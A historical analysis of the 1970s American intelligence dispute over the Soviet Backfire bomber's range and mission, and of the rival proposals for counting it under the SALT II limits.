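The panel then argued that the dispute was academic, because every Backfire that the United States had seen carried a refueling probe. A single refueling would add 1,500 to 2,000 miles to the range, and two would give the aircraft a radius of more than 3,000 nautical miles even by the CIA's estimate. The panel pointed out that the United States regarded its own FB-111 as a strategic bomber, although its unrefueled radius was shorter than any estimate for the Backfire. American planners planned two refuelings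 for a typical FB-111 mission, which gave it a total range of about 6,400 nautical miles.

The comparison with the FB-111 was fair except for the shortage of Soviet tankers. The 1972 estimate listed 50, all converted Bisons, which also had to refuel the Bear and Bison bombers. If each refueling took one tanker, refueling 25 Backfires twice would have required the entire fleet. Team B knew about the shortage but answered that the Soviet Union was experimenting with a tanker version of the Il-76 transport and could build a sizable tanker force fairly quickly. In the following years, however, satellite imagery showed no tanker buildup to support the Backfire.

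The panel also took an expansion of the Kazan factory as a sign that production might rise. Keegan had made a similar argument, and the CIA replied that 20 percent more floor space could just as well be for maintenance. The panel forecast perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had built 235 by 1984.

### What the two ranges meant on a map

The table gives the shortest distances over the globe, in nautical miles, from Anadyr and from Murmansk, which is on the Kola Peninsula near Norway. The return figures are the total range a bomber would need to reach the city and return to the same base.

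| City | From Murmansk, one way | From Murmansk, return | From Anadyr, one way | From Anadyr, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchorage | 2,990 | 5,980 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Seattle | 3,720 | 7,440 | 2,140 | 4,280 |
| Los Angeles | 4,490 | 8,980 | 2,920 | 5,840 |
| Chicago | 3,650 | 7,300 | 3,280 | 6,560 |
| New York | 3,480 | 6,960 | 3,650 | 7,300 |
| Washington | 3,640 | 7,280 | 3,680 | 7,360 |
| Miami | 4,430 | 8,860 | 4,310 | 8,620 |

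With a range of 3,700 nautical miles, a Backfire from Murmansk could just reach New York, Washington or Chicago on a one-way flight. From Anadyr it could reach every city in the table except Miami, though Washington would be only 20 miles inside its limit. Anchorage was the only city it could attack and return from. With the Air Force's figure of 5,400 miles, it could reach all seven cities one way from either base, but it could return only from Anchorage and Seattle, and only to Anadyr.

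Under either estimate, the Backfire could reach the United States but could not fly the ordinary return mission of a heavy bomber. These distances assume a straight course, no fuel reserve and no detour around air defenses, so flights that barely succeed in the calculations would probably have failed in practice.

The estimates led to different conclusions about where a Backfire would have to take off and land. The Backfire base at Poltava, in Ukraine, is about 4,200 miles from New York. By the CIA's figures, a bomber from Poltava could not reach New York without first moving to a northern base. By the Air Force's figure, it could bomb New York and, in theory, fly another 1,140 miles to Havana, for a total of 5,340 miles.

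Donald Rumsfeld, Ford's second defense secretary, said in a statement quoted by Heritage that even without Arctic bases or refueling, Backfires could cover virtually all of the United States on one-way missions and land in third countries. Such missions required a range close to the Air Force's estimate. If the CIA's estimate was right, the Soviet Union would have had to move its Backfires north before an attack. According to the 1972 estimate, sending large numbers of medium bombers through Arctic bases would cause serious problems with airfield space and supplies.

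### An estimate from a magazine photograph

One check on the official figures came from outside the government. In January 1977, the American magazine *Aviation Week* published a grainy photograph of a Backfire in flight. Bill Sweetman and Doug Richardson of the British magazine *Flight International* enlarged it and traced the outline with a device their magazine's artists used to turn photographs into drawings. Estimates of the aircraft's main dimensions had already been published. Sweetman and Richardson drew a grid parallel to the line between the wingtips and to the length of the fuselage, used it to produce views of the aircraft from above and from the side, and then estimated its volume.

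Sweetman and Richardson assumed that fuel filled only part of the spare volume. The outer wings were too thin to hold much, and the tanks could not extend forward as far as the cockpit because almost all the fuel would then have been ahead of the aircraft's center of gravity. As the engines burned it, the balance would have shifted more than the short tail could correct. They estimated that the Backfire carried 50 tonnes of fuel and concluded that it could not fly as far as the Air Force claimed.

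Britain's Ministry of Defence told a colleague of the two journalists that the figure was badly wrong. An engineer at McDonnell Douglas phoned, puzzled that they had reached the same numbers as his team. Sweetman later learned that the team had been working for the CIA. The magazine's estimate was within 8 percent of the 54 tonnes given in the Tupolev fact sheet.

This is good evidence about the fuel, because the journalists had no access to the secret data and used a different method from the CIA's. It is less direct evidence about range, which also depends on the engines and drag. The best test of range is the post-Cold War figure of 3,700 nautical miles. The Space Review does not give the load or flight profile behind it, so small differences from the CIA's estimate mean little. But the Air Force's estimate exceeded that figure by 1,700 miles, or 46 percent, and a reasonable change in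 the load probably would not close that gap.

### The charges of slanting

Each side accused the other of fitting the evidence to its policy. Critics of the CIA suspected it of helping Kissinger, who wanted a compromise on the bomber. In August 1976, the press column *Reckless Concession* called the new analysis "politically convenient" and said it had cut the range to about half the previous figure. On 13 September, *Aviation Week* alleged that officials had manipulated the intelligence. In 1978, Heritage also suggested that political motives might have influenced the lower estimates, and that new evidence increasingly supported a range of about 6,000 miles.

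George Bush, the CIA director, was furious. In a reply to the magazine, held in the same file as the *Letter to the Honorable Howard H. Baker, Jr. from George Bush* (1976), he denied ever receiving a suggestion to slant intelligence and predicted that the analysts would resign before doing so. Bush also told President Ford that the analysts felt they had not withheld or slanted anything, and he considered asking a congressional oversight committee to investigate. Denials by the accused are weak evidence, but the willingness to accept an outside inquiry gives them some weight.

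Other agencies knew of the CIA's analysis in April 1975, weeks after the American delegation in Geneva presented a draft treaty that counted the Backfire. In March 1977, the official American position was still that the bomber was comparable to the Bison and belonged under the limits. The CIA's result therefore undercut the government's declared policy for about two years, even if it suited Kissinger's private aims. The director had testified to Congress about the bomber's range several times before the new analysis, which helps explain why the change looked sudden and suspicious.

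The column also misstated the size of the change. A reduction from 5,200 to between 3,525 and 4,150 nautical miles is 20 to 32 percent. Team B complained that the CIA had halved the Backfire's payload, and the columnist may have confused that with the cut in range. More importantly, the CIA's range estimate proved to be about right. An honest reading of the evidence is enough to explain the estimate, and nothing in the published record shows that anyone ordered a lower number.

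The most serious accusation against the Air Force is that Keegan tried to coerce the contractor. According to Sweetman, the McDonnell Douglas engineer said that Keegan had threatened to interfere with the company's F-15 contract unless the team changed its results, and that the chief executive, Sanford McDonnell, refused. The only source for this is the unnamed engineer, whose account Sweetman published in 2015, almost four decades after the event. The account may well be true, but it does not show that Keegan knew the longer range was wrong. He had defended a similar figure since 1972, before the CIA's revision and before the Backfire was an issue at SALT.

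Ordinary errors of judgment could have produced the Air Force's estimate. Robert M. Clark, who wrote a textbook on intelligence analysis, argues that analysts had expected a new Soviet intercontinental bomber and selected evidence that fit. He adds that an American bomber of the Backfire's size could easily have had intercontinental range, but Soviet bombers used fuel less efficiently. This mistake, in which analysts assume that an opponent builds and thinks as they do, is called mirror-imaging.

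The Air Force also had a history of high estimates and an interest in making them, since a larger bomber threat strengthened the case for its own programs. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter in a CIA-published history, Garthoff recalls that during the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, the intelligence agencies accepted Air Force projections of 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. But the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 tankers.

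But Keegan and Team B had some reason to distrust low estimates of Soviet capabilities. Garthoff also records that the 1964 estimate predicted 400 to 700 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1970; the actual number was 1,371. Even the Air Force's dissenting forecast of 600 to 900 was far too low. Many analysts believed that underestimating a threat could lead to defeat, while overestimating it would only waste money. That may be a reasonable basis for planning defenses, but it doesn't make a worst-case estimate of an airplane's range accurate. A treaty limit based on that estimate would have counted the Backfire for a capability it probably did not have.

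The agencies were still divided in September 1978. The DIA and the intelligence chiefs of the Army and Air Force maintained in another joint estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Forces for Peripheral Attack* (1978), that the Backfire posed a significant threat to the contiguous United States.

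## What the Backfire was for

At a meeting of the National Security Council (1975) on 22 December, General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that nobody claimed the Backfire had missions against the United States. He said the aircraft were "designed and intended for peripheral attack", meaning against targets around the edges of the Soviet Union. He added that the only question was their range, and that they could attack the United States.

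Mission was therefore a test separate from range. The Backfire was a theater weapon, even on the Air Force's range figure, if a weapon's status depended on the job its owner had given it. But if status depended on the most a commander could do with the weapon in a war, the Backfire was strategic even on the CIA's figure.

### The evidence for a theater and naval role

The Soviet Union bought the Backfire mainly to replace older medium bombers. In 1978, according to the CIA, Long Range Aviation had about 650 intermediate-range bombers, most of them Badgers and Blinders, and only about 140 Bears and Bisons. The US agencies expected it to have 200 to 270 Backfires by 1988, mostly replacing the older aircraft. Kissinger told the December 1975 meeting that Long Range Aviation was not like the American Strategic Air Command and might have no strategic mission. William Colby, then the CIA director,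 agreed that the Soviets basically used missiles for that mission.

In the 1978 estimate, the agencies also expected such bombers to attack airfields and nuclear storage sites while the fighting was still conventional, to reduce the enemy's nuclear forces. In a nuclear war, missiles would hit the urgent targets, and the bombers would probably attack troop concentrations, depots and industrial centers. The Backfire was better than its predecessors at getting through air defenses and returning to fly again, though a one-way flight to America would have wasted the second advantage.

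Half the force belonged to the Soviet navy. The Backfire's AS-6 missile could fly level to the target area, find its target with its own radar and then dive, which the Heritage Foundation thought especially dangerous to ships. Dudney and Boyne report in a 2015 profile for *Air Force Magazine* that Backfires made simulated attacks on American naval groups in the 1970s. They say the bomber's main task in a war with NATO was to destroy the harbors and airfields through which American supplies would reach Europe.

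The Backfire's design also suggested that it was meant for defended targets at moderate distances. The Space Review says its swing wings and pointed shape suggest a supersonic dash and low flight through heavily defended areas. Supersonic and low-level flight both use a lot of fuel, so a bomber designed only to reach Chicago would probably have been slower and larger. This evidence is limited, however, because the American B-1 also had swing wings and was meant for intercontinental missions.

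The first Backfire bases were in the southwestern Soviet Union. Croker writes that a Long Range Aviation squadron there received 18 Backfires in early 1975, and that a naval unit near the Black Sea began long-range reconnaissance flights the same year. These bases were well placed for attacks on southern Europe or ships in the Mediterranean, but poorly placed for attacks on the United States. The later deployment to the Kola Peninsula is harder to interpret, because the peninsula is close to the Norwegian Sea, where NATO carriers might operate, but also offers a shorter route to New York than Anadyr does.

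Some of the best evidence for the theater role comes from people who doubted it. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), by Team B, the outside panel that challenged the CIA, concedes that one could make a case for a purely peripheral and naval bomber. The Soviet Union had no sizable tanker fleet. American intelligence had seen very little refueling practice, the training flights were fairly short, and no Backfires had moved through forward bases such as Anadyr. The point about forward bases may soon have become outdated, since Croker mentions later reconnaissance flights from Anadyr. Those flights suggest that the base could handle the aircraft, though they were not rehearsals for an attack on America.

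### What could have changed the role

Team B suggested that the Soviet Union had designed the Backfire for both roles and would choose between them as a war developed. The panel's most direct evidence was the bomber's refueling probe, which would have little use on a short flight to Germany. But a probe would also help a naval crew search for ships far out in the Atlantic, so it did not show that the Soviets planned to bomb America.

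Colby showed the National Security Council a map of what the Backfire could reach. A Backfire that started from an Arctic base and refueled once in the air could attack part of the continental United States and return. If the crew flew on to Cuba instead, the bomber could reach the whole country without refueling or using an Arctic base. This second claim assumed the longer range estimate, which the agencies then generally accepted.

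The Soviet military ridiculed the idea. *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* reports that in talks in Moscow on 20 April 1978, the Soviets suggested that the Backfire lacked the range for such missions. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wanted General Rowny, the Joint Chiefs' representative, to try flying one from the Soviet Union to Cuba without refueling, and promised flowers for his widow.

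The joke was accurate about Cuba. Havana is about 4,600 nautical miles from Murmansk and 4,400 from Anadyr by the shortest routes. The Backfire's range, as became known after the Cold War, was 3,700 miles, so Rowny would have come down at least 700 miles short, even without a detour to bomb a city. He would have reached Cuba only if the range had been as long as the Air Force estimated.

On paper, a Backfire flying from Anadyr could also have bombed Los Angeles and landed in Mexico instead of Cuba, with fuel for another 600 miles. Los Angeles is 2,920 miles from Anadyr, and the Mexican border is little more than 100 miles farther on. Mexico was not a Soviet ally and might have detained the crew, but Soviet leaders fighting a nuclear war might have accepted that. Colby told the Council he had been interested to learn that the United States planned one-way missions for its own B-52s, so American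 officials could not dismiss the idea as absurd.

The Soviet Union could also have improved the aircraft. According to Croker, the Defense Department thought the Soviets could add fuel tanks outside the Backfire or in its weapons bay fairly quickly. Better engines, improved aerodynamics or a longer fuselage would take more work.

Extra tanks would have increased the Backfire's range only modestly. Using the empty weight in Croker's table, a Backfire with 54 tonnes of fuel and 10,000 pounds of weapons weighs about 244,000 pounds, which is 26,000 pounds (12 tonnes) below its maximum takeoff weight. By the Breguet equation, filling that margin with fuel adds about 15 percent to the range, ignoring the weight and drag of the tanks. This would extend a range of 3,700 miles to about 4,250, still not enough to reach Havana. If the Backfire already carried the 68 tonnes of fuel in Croker's table,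 it could take on almost no more without exceeding its maximum takeoff weight.

Team B also pointed to the Fencer, a new Soviet strike aircraft similar to the F-111 but slightly smaller. The Fencer was harder to see on radar than the Backfire and could bomb more accurately in bad weather. Soviet factories were building about five a month, and from bases near the Polish border the aircraft could easily reach most of NATO's vital targets. The panel asked why the Soviets needed so many Fencers if the Backfire was mainly for the same job, and thought the two forces together would be larger than the peripheral mission required.

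The Soviet Union had long assigned more weapons to Europe and Asia than American analysts might have thought necessary. In 1978, besides its bombers, it still had about 500 launchers for older medium- and intermediate-range missiles, and it was deploying a new missile, the SS-20. The CIA also believed that about 300 Soviet ICBMs had probably once had targets in these regions. A surplus of weapons for Europe was therefore weak evidence that some of them were meant for America. The Fencer also had no bearing on the naval half of the Backfire force, whose role Team B accepted as well established.

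### How the agencies divided in 1976

In the December 1976 national estimate, quoted by The Space Review, all the agencies thought it likely that the Soviets would keep assigning the Backfire to theater and naval missions. They disagreed about whether some Backfires would also receive missions against the United States.

The CIA, the State Department and the rest of the majority thought this unlikely. They reasoned that if the Soviets wanted to use any substantial number of Backfires against America, they would almost certainly first improve the aircraft or build suitable tankers. American intelligence could watch for either step, but doing so would give less warning of a small number of one-way flights, which would have needed neither.

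Four organizations dissented from that judgment: the Defense Intelligence Agency, the intelligence staffs of the Army and the Air Force, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which was responsible for American nuclear weapons. They accepted that peripheral and naval attack were the Backfire's main missions at the time. But they argued that the Soviets could use its longer range whenever they chose, so the bomber "clearly poses a threat" even without new tankers or improvements. Naval intelligence did not join the dissent, although American ships were among the bomber's main targets.

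Only Air Force intelligence went further and predicted that part of the force would have missions against the contiguous United States. The Space Review accuses General Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, of confusing capability with intent, because he argued that the Soviets would use the Backfire strategically because they could. The criticism fits this prediction, which lacked direct evidence such as an expanding tanker fleet, but not the other three dissenters, who said only that the possibility was dangerous. A year earlier, General Brown, also an Air Force officer, had told the Council that nobody was making the claim that Keegan's staff now made.

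### The Joint Chiefs' argument from capability

The Joint Chiefs could therefore accept nearly everything in the case for a theater role and still want the bomber counted. Croker reports that the military consistently held that arms agreements must rest on capabilities and not on intent. Applied to the Backfire, the argument runs:

1. Agreements must rest on what weapons can do, because intentions can change.
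2. The Backfire can reach the United States.
3. The Backfire must therefore count toward the aggregate.

There was good reason to accept the first premise. The treaty was to last until 1985, and Colby told the Council that Brezhnev's authority was slowly declining along with his health. He expected a long succession struggle in which the marshals' preferences would probably carry more weight. A new leader might abandon a 1975 plan to keep the Backfire for Europe, but would still have the aircraft. Capabilities change too, as the possible improvements to the Backfire showed, but they usually change more slowly than plans and in ways that satellites are more likely to detect.

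The second premise was true, even on the CIA's range figure, if one-way flights counted.

Even so, the conclusion follows only if every aircraft able to reach the other superpower's homeland must count, and that rule covers far more than the Backfire. Carl Duckett, a CIA official, told the Council that the Badger had a combat radius of 1,500 nautical miles. Its one-way range was therefore about 3,000, enough to reach Seattle from Anadyr and just enough to reach Los Angeles. If the Blinders could fly as far, the rule would have added about 600 older Soviet bombers to the total, a quarter of the 2,400 that the ceiling allowed. On the American side, it would have included the FB-111 and the fighter-bombers in Europe, which the Chiefs did not want to count.

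The Chiefs could make a narrower argument from the Backfire's size and modernity. They compared it with the accepted heavy bombers and pointed out that it was the only Long Range Aviation bomber still in production. The Heritage paper adds that its payload was similar to the Bison's. On this view, the Badger could be left out of the count because it was old and being phased out, and the FB-111 because it was small.

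The comparison with the Bison was fair for payload, but for range it depended on the disputed estimates. On the CIA's figures, the Backfire had only about two-thirds of the Bison's radius. A larger airplane also did not necessarily carry more bombs. The Heritage paper lists a payload of 20,000 pounds for the Backfire and 37,500 for the smaller FB-111.

The Backfire's modernity supported the Chiefs' case even less. Its speed and ability to fly low were most valuable against strong air defenses, which NATO had in Europe. General Brown told the Council that the United States had no air defenses "to speak of". An old Bison might therefore have got through too. So the Backfire's advantages over older bombers mattered more for its theater role than for an attack on America.

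The FB-111 caused the Chiefs the most trouble, because the United States planned to use it against Soviet targets. A rule based on capability would have counted both aircraft, and a rule based on mission would have counted only the FB-111. A size limit could have produced the result the Chiefs wanted, but they would have had to give up the principle that a weapon's reach determines whether it is strategic.

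To be consistent, the Chiefs could have agreed to count the FB-111, since the force was small and the United States had room for it under the ceiling. But the same principle covered the fighter-bombers in Europe, which they would have found harder to accept because Washington had worked for years to keep those aircraft out of the talks.

### The State Department's argument from deployment

The State Department started from how the Soviet Union had used the aircraft. In Croker's summary, its officials granted that the Backfire could marginally reach the United States but denied that this made it a strategic weapon. They considered it a very capable medium bomber, best suited by design to that role. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added that intelligence analysts had predicted in 1975 that the Backfire would have a mainly peripheral role, and that later deployments had confirmed this.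 This gave the argument some weight, because the analysts made their prediction when only a few Backfires were in service and the Soviets could still have based the rest elsewhere.

The SALT staff of Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, came to a similar view. They called the Backfire either the world's best medium bomber or its worst heavy bomber. They thought that in a strategic role it could only "make the rubble bounce" after Soviet missiles had destroyed their targets.

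The argument assumes that a weapon's deployment shows its purpose. This was more convincing for the naval Backfires than for those in Long Range Aviation, which also flew the Bear and Bison heavy bombers. Belonging to that service did not show whether a bomber was meant for theater or intercontinental missions, particularly as the CIA saw signs that the Soviets might use some of their heavy bombers in Europe or Asia. For the Long Range Aviation half of the Backfire force, the bases, training and lack of tankers were better evidence of purpose than the service itself.

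It also assumes that a weapon should count according to its main purpose. Like the Chiefs' rule, this assumption has consequences its supporters would not have accepted. Soviet ICBMs aimed at Europe or China would have dropped out of the SALT total, although crews could have retargeted them at the United States. Negotiators counted every ICBM launcher regardless of its target, and nobody in Washington wanted to change that.

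The Soviets described the Backfire as a theater weapon. In *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant*, a January 1976 cable from Moscow, Kissinger reported that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to the United States, had "guaranteed" that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, would never agree to count the bomber because it "has been sold as a peripheral attack system." This suggests that the program's backers had won approval by promising a weapon for Europe, Asia and the sea. If so, counting it would have forced the leadership to give up other weapons to make room for an aircraft it had never thought of as strategic.

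Dobrynin had an obvious interest in persuading Kissinger to drop the subject, and the cable records only one sentence of what he told him. But his account fits the bomber's design and deployments, and it helps explain why the Soviet position hardly changed. It is weak evidence of how the General Staff might have used the bombers once it had them.

A panel of the House Armed Services Committee criticized the proposed Soviet assurances about the Backfire, calling limits that held only in peacetime "wholly irrelevant if not patently ridiculous." An attack on the United States would use whatever weapons existed at the time, so the panel cared about the bomber's effect in a war. The same reasoning applied to limits on deployment. Kissinger had raised a similar worry at the December 1975 meeting, when he asked whether the United States would abandon SALT if the Soviets moved their bombers through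 Arctic bases during a crisis.

The panel was right that bases and orders can change quickly. A Backfire could fly from Ukraine to the Arctic in a few hours, and its peacetime base would not prevent it from going on to attack an American city. But building a tanker fleet and giving crews long practice in refueling from it take months or years, so the Soviet Union could not have done either in a crisis. In November 1977, Vance and Paul Warnke, the chief American arms negotiator, told senators they were confident that satellites and other sensors could detect the pairing of Backfires with tankers. Peacetime evidence therefore indicated that a Backfire attack on America would consist mostly of one-way flights by crews with little training for them.

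Such an attack would also have left fewer bombers for the missions in Europe and at sea that the Soviets had bought them to perform. The panel calculated that about 400 Backfires would increase the explosive power the Soviet Union could deliver by 25 to 30 percent. Using all of that added power against the United States would have required sending the whole force, including the naval half. Soviet commanders might have done so in some circumstances, or held back a few dozen aircraft for a later strike. But the size of the total force was a poor guide to how many bombers were likely to attack the United States.

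The panel's reasoning also applied to American aircraft, such as the F-111s that Kissinger had imagined sending to Europe. CIA analysts met the same difficulty in 1978, when they compared the nuclear forces that each side and its allies could use in a regional war. When they counted only long-range weapons mainly intended for such a war, the Soviet side had a clear lead over NATO. The lead became slight when they added shorter-range aircraft and missiles whose crews were ready for nuclear attacks on land targets. It became large again when they also added weapons that would need a new mission, new equipment or more training, including Soviet Naval Aviation's Backfires and 67 American FB-111s.

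## Attempts to count the Backfire, 1974 to 1978

From early 1975, American officials proposed a series of rules for counting the Backfire. Some rules would have included the bomber in the aggregate, while others would have given it a separate limit or left it out in return for something else. The Soviet Union rejected every rule that would have counted it.

### The price of full inclusion

In January 1975, Kissinger listed the definition of a heavy bomber among four issues to settle before the Vladivostok terms could become a treaty (Kissinger 1975, *Meeting of the National Security Council*). The American draft of March 1975 treated the Backfire as a heavy bomber, so every Backfire would have counted toward the aggregate limit of 2,400.

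Counting the Backfire would have required much larger Soviet reductions. In the data exchanged with the signed treaty in June 1979, the Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 missile launchers on submarines and 156 heavy bombers, a total of 2,504. That was 254 more than the ceiling of 2,250 planned for 1981. If a projected force of 400 Backfires had also counted, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 654 weapons, about a quarter of everything it had declared. It could have reduced that number only by building fewer Backfires. The United States declared 2,283 weapons and would have had to remove 33, whether or not the Backfire counted.

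Kissinger used similar numbers at the National Security Council meeting of 17 September 1975. According to the minutes published by the Office of the Historian, he thought it highly improbable that Brezhnev had included the Backfire when he presented the 2,400 ceiling to the Politburo. In Kissinger's view, Brezhnev would now have to tell the Politburo that the country must give up either the bomber or 400 other weapons. Kissinger also pointed out that without an agreement the Backfire would face no limit.

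James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, shared this view of the negotiating problem, although his department had pressed hardest for inclusion. "We agree we will lose this ultimately," he told the Council. He wanted to keep the Backfire demand for a while, then trade it for better terms on cruise missiles. Within six months of the draft treaty, at least the Pentagon's leadership had come to see full inclusion as something to bargain with.

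### Cruise missiles and the "hybrid" category

Cruise missiles were the other large question Vladivostok had left open. The agreed record counted air-to-surface missiles with a range above 600 kilometers. The Soviets took this to include cruise missiles, but Schlesinger maintained that the Americans had been talking only about ballistic ones. The United States was well ahead in the technology, and William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, put the lead at eight to ten years. Soviet negotiators complained that American heavy bombers alone could end up with 11,000 cruise missiles, a number Kissinger said they had found in *Aviation Week*.

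Cruise missiles were also hard to classify, for much the same reasons as the Backfire. According to the foreword to Huisken's monograph on cruise missiles in SALT II, outsiders cannot reliably work out a cruise missile's range or warhead from its appearance, test flights, or the ship or aircraft that carries it. The same weapon might attack a ship in the Mediterranean or a city in the Soviet Union.

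Each side had a dual-role system that the other wanted to limit. At the September meeting, Kissinger suggested accepting the Soviet claim that the Backfire was not strategic, and balancing it against certain American cruise missiles outside the 2,400 limit. Schlesinger proposed a separate limit of 200 or perhaps 250 Backfires, and in return wanted Soviet negotiators to stop raising the issue of the forward-based systems. According to CIA director William Colby, the Soviet Union had 60 or 70 Backfires at the time.

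*Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State (Sonnenfeldt)*, by Sonnenfeldt and Lodal, describes the proposal that emerged a few days later, which would give each side a separate limit of 275 "marginally strategic systems". The Soviet Union could use its places for Backfires, and the United States could use its places for FB-111s and for sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges between 600 and 2,000 kilometers. Officials soon called these "hybrid" systems. Kissinger later remembered the limit as 300, but the 75 FB-111s and 200 cruise missiles he remembered it covering add up to 275.

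This rule would have let the Soviet Union keep all its existing weapons and add about 200 more Backfires. It counted one bomber as equal to one cruise missile, which was generous to the Soviet side given what each could carry. But Brezhnev would have had to accept that the Backfire was at least partly strategic. In October he rejected both the numbers and the idea of treating the bomber as a hybrid, as Kissinger told the Council the following July (Ford Library, *Minutes National Security Council Meeting*, 1976). The Soviets answered that the Backfire did not belong in SALT and that cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometers did.

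The forward-based systems help explain why the Soviet Union so disliked the idea of a limit of any size on the Backfire. It had dropped its demand to count those systems, which could strike Soviet territory from bases near it. If it then accepted a limit on the Backfire because that aircraft could reach America, it would have conceded that reaching the other side's territory made Soviet systems count but not American ones. Kissinger told the Council in January 1976 that the Politburo would probably ask why the Backfire should count if the forward-based systems did not.

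### Counting only new aircraft

A milder proposal was to count the Backfire but exempt the bombers the Soviet Union already had. In September 1975 Kissinger described a version that would leave 100 Backfires and the American FB-111s out of the aggregate and count any further Backfires. He thought this a little phony, since the United States had the FB-111s anyway, and it would in practice raise the ceiling to 2,500. Ford said it would be hard to sell at home, where critics already called 2,400 too high.

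The administration returned to the idea in January 1976, proposing a cutoff date instead of a number. Accounts of the offer differ on the date, but a briefing paper at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library gives it as 3 October 1977, the day the 1972 Interim Agreement was due to expire. Backfires produced before then would be exempt, and later ones would count toward the 2,400. At the Council meeting of 19 January, Ford also mentioned the same date as a possible deadline for negotiating on the Backfire under a different option, which may have caused some of the confusion.

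With a cut-off date, the Soviet Union would have had to count only the Backfires it added after that date. The United States could have verified this by satellite, because interpreters needed only the number of Backfires on the cut-off date and the number later. But the date was almost 21 months away, so the Soviet Union could have exempted more bombers by speeding up production at the Kazan factory.

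Ford understood that the first 120 aircraft would not be counted. That number was probably too high, since the Soviet Union had built only 131 by the summer of 1979. As a fallback, Kissinger could also offer to leave about 115 tankers and other special versions of the Bear and Bison out of the count. According to the Office of the Historian's minutes of that meeting, he argued that the Soviets could convert these aircraft to bombers as easily as they could use Backfires for intercontinental missions. Leaving them out therefore amounted to exempting another 115 Backfires, for a total of 235. Another option before the Council, a separate ceiling of 300, would have allowed only 65 more.

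Kissinger gave the first version to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, on 14 January. Dobrynin replied that no variant that counted the Backfire in the 2,400 was possible. Kissinger was not surprised. He told the Council that the Soviets had already rejected the September proposal, which had been more generous.

The small difference between 235 and 300 shows that officials were by then arguing less about how many Backfires the Soviet Union would have than about how the treaty would describe them. Ford asked for a military estimate of what the two options would mean. He suspected that the one that counted the Backfire might be worse for the United States, because it also counted each ship with long-range cruise missiles against the ceiling of 1,320. Donald Rumsfeld, who had replaced Schlesinger, thought that option would still be easier to defend than the others, though he was especially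 concerned about the precedent it would set for handling gray-area weapons in later talks.

### 275 bombers against 25 ships

At the same meeting, Kissinger suggested a five-year agreement. The Soviet Union could have 250 or 275 Backfires until 1982, and the United States could put long-range cruise missiles on no more than 25 surface ships. He told the Council that this "constrains us not at all", because the missiles would not enter service before 1980 and the navy would not have 25 such ships by 1982. When the agreement ended, the United States would be ready to deploy cruise missiles in large numbers, and the Soviets would have a reason to negotiate.

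Kissinger began the Moscow talks on 21 January by bringing up the cut-off date. Brezhnev again denied that the Backfire was strategic and presented an official combat radius of 2,200 kilometers, which a Soviet general raised to 2,400 for flight at higher altitude. The United States was proposing to allow ship-launched cruise missiles with ranges of up to 2,500 kilometers, so Kissinger argued that these missiles and the Backfire had a similar reach and could share a category.

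The comparison was useful in negotiations but unsound, because it set a missile's range against a bomber's combat radius. By Brezhnev's own figure, the Backfire could fly about 4,400 kilometers one way.

That evening Kissinger offered to allow 275 Backfires in exchange for 25 ships until the end of 1982, with the aggregate cut from 2,400 to 2,300 by 1980. His cable from Moscow and a working group's table from the week after the offer both give 2,300 by 1980, though in July he recalled a cut to below 2,300 by 1982. The offer depended on agreement about everything else.

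The National Security Council met in Washington a few hours later, when it was past midnight in Moscow. Its members had read Kissinger's plan to propose 250 Backfires and 25 ships. Admiral James Holloway was sitting in for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. According to the minutes, filed with *Talking Points for Today's NSC Meeting on SALT* (Scowcroft, 1976), he said the navy had no program to put such missiles on surface ships. It would have six suitable ships by 1982, all nuclear cruisers, and perhaps 10 to 15 if it gave the work the highest priority. Ford said he was dumbfounded, because he had understood from the Pentagon's own proposals that these ships were a serious counterweight to the Backfire.

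Holloway also thought the exchange was unequal. A Backfire could carry four bombs of 3.5 megatons each, so 250 of them could deliver 1,000 bombs totaling 3,500 megatons. Twenty-five American ships with eight missiles each would have carried 200 warheads totaling a few dozen megatons. Clements said the ratio was backward and should be "250 ships and 25 Backfires". He added that ships were less flexible than bombers, and that nobody could trade seriously with Brezhnev while he gave the bomber a range half the American estimate.

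Brent Scowcroft, Ford's national security adviser, replied that SALT had never required matching weapons, since a fully loaded B-52 and a single-warhead submarine missile each counted as one. He saw the offer as a way to set two gray-area weapons aside for five years and stop the Backfire roughly where it was. Fred Ikle, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, disliked the ten-to-one ratio but thought a five-year agreement would give the United States some leverage to keep the number of Backfires low.

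Holloway's calculation was correct, but it compared the wrong things. Most of the American ships did not exist, while the Backfires would exist with or without a treaty. The deal would have held the Soviets to 275 Backfires instead of the 375 that Scowcroft expected them to build by 1982. In return, the United States would have agreed not to equip more than 25 ships, which by Holloway's account it would not have done anyway, so on those figures the deal was a good one.

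The projection was too high, however. The Soviet Union had built only 235 Backfires by 1984, so a limit of 275 might never have made a difference. But Soviet planners might have built more if Brezhnev had not later made a promise about the production rate.

Kissinger was angry when he read the report of the meeting. In a cable in the Ford Library's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* file, he complained that the Joint Chiefs had first called the number of ships too low, because they might want hundreds, and were now calling it too high. Two days earlier, General Brown had said that about 200 existing ships could take the missiles. His statement was compatible with Holloway's, because Brown was describing what the ships could carry and Holloway what the navy planned. The same distinction between capability and plans divided officials over the Backfire, and in the dispute over ships the Pentagon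 used whichever suited its argument at the time.

The proposal to cut the aggregate dismayed the Soviet negotiators, and Brezhnev said he could not revise the Vladivostok agreement. He did not reject the ideas outright that night, but he never accepted a numerical limit on the bomber, so the quarrel in Washington did not decide the outcome.

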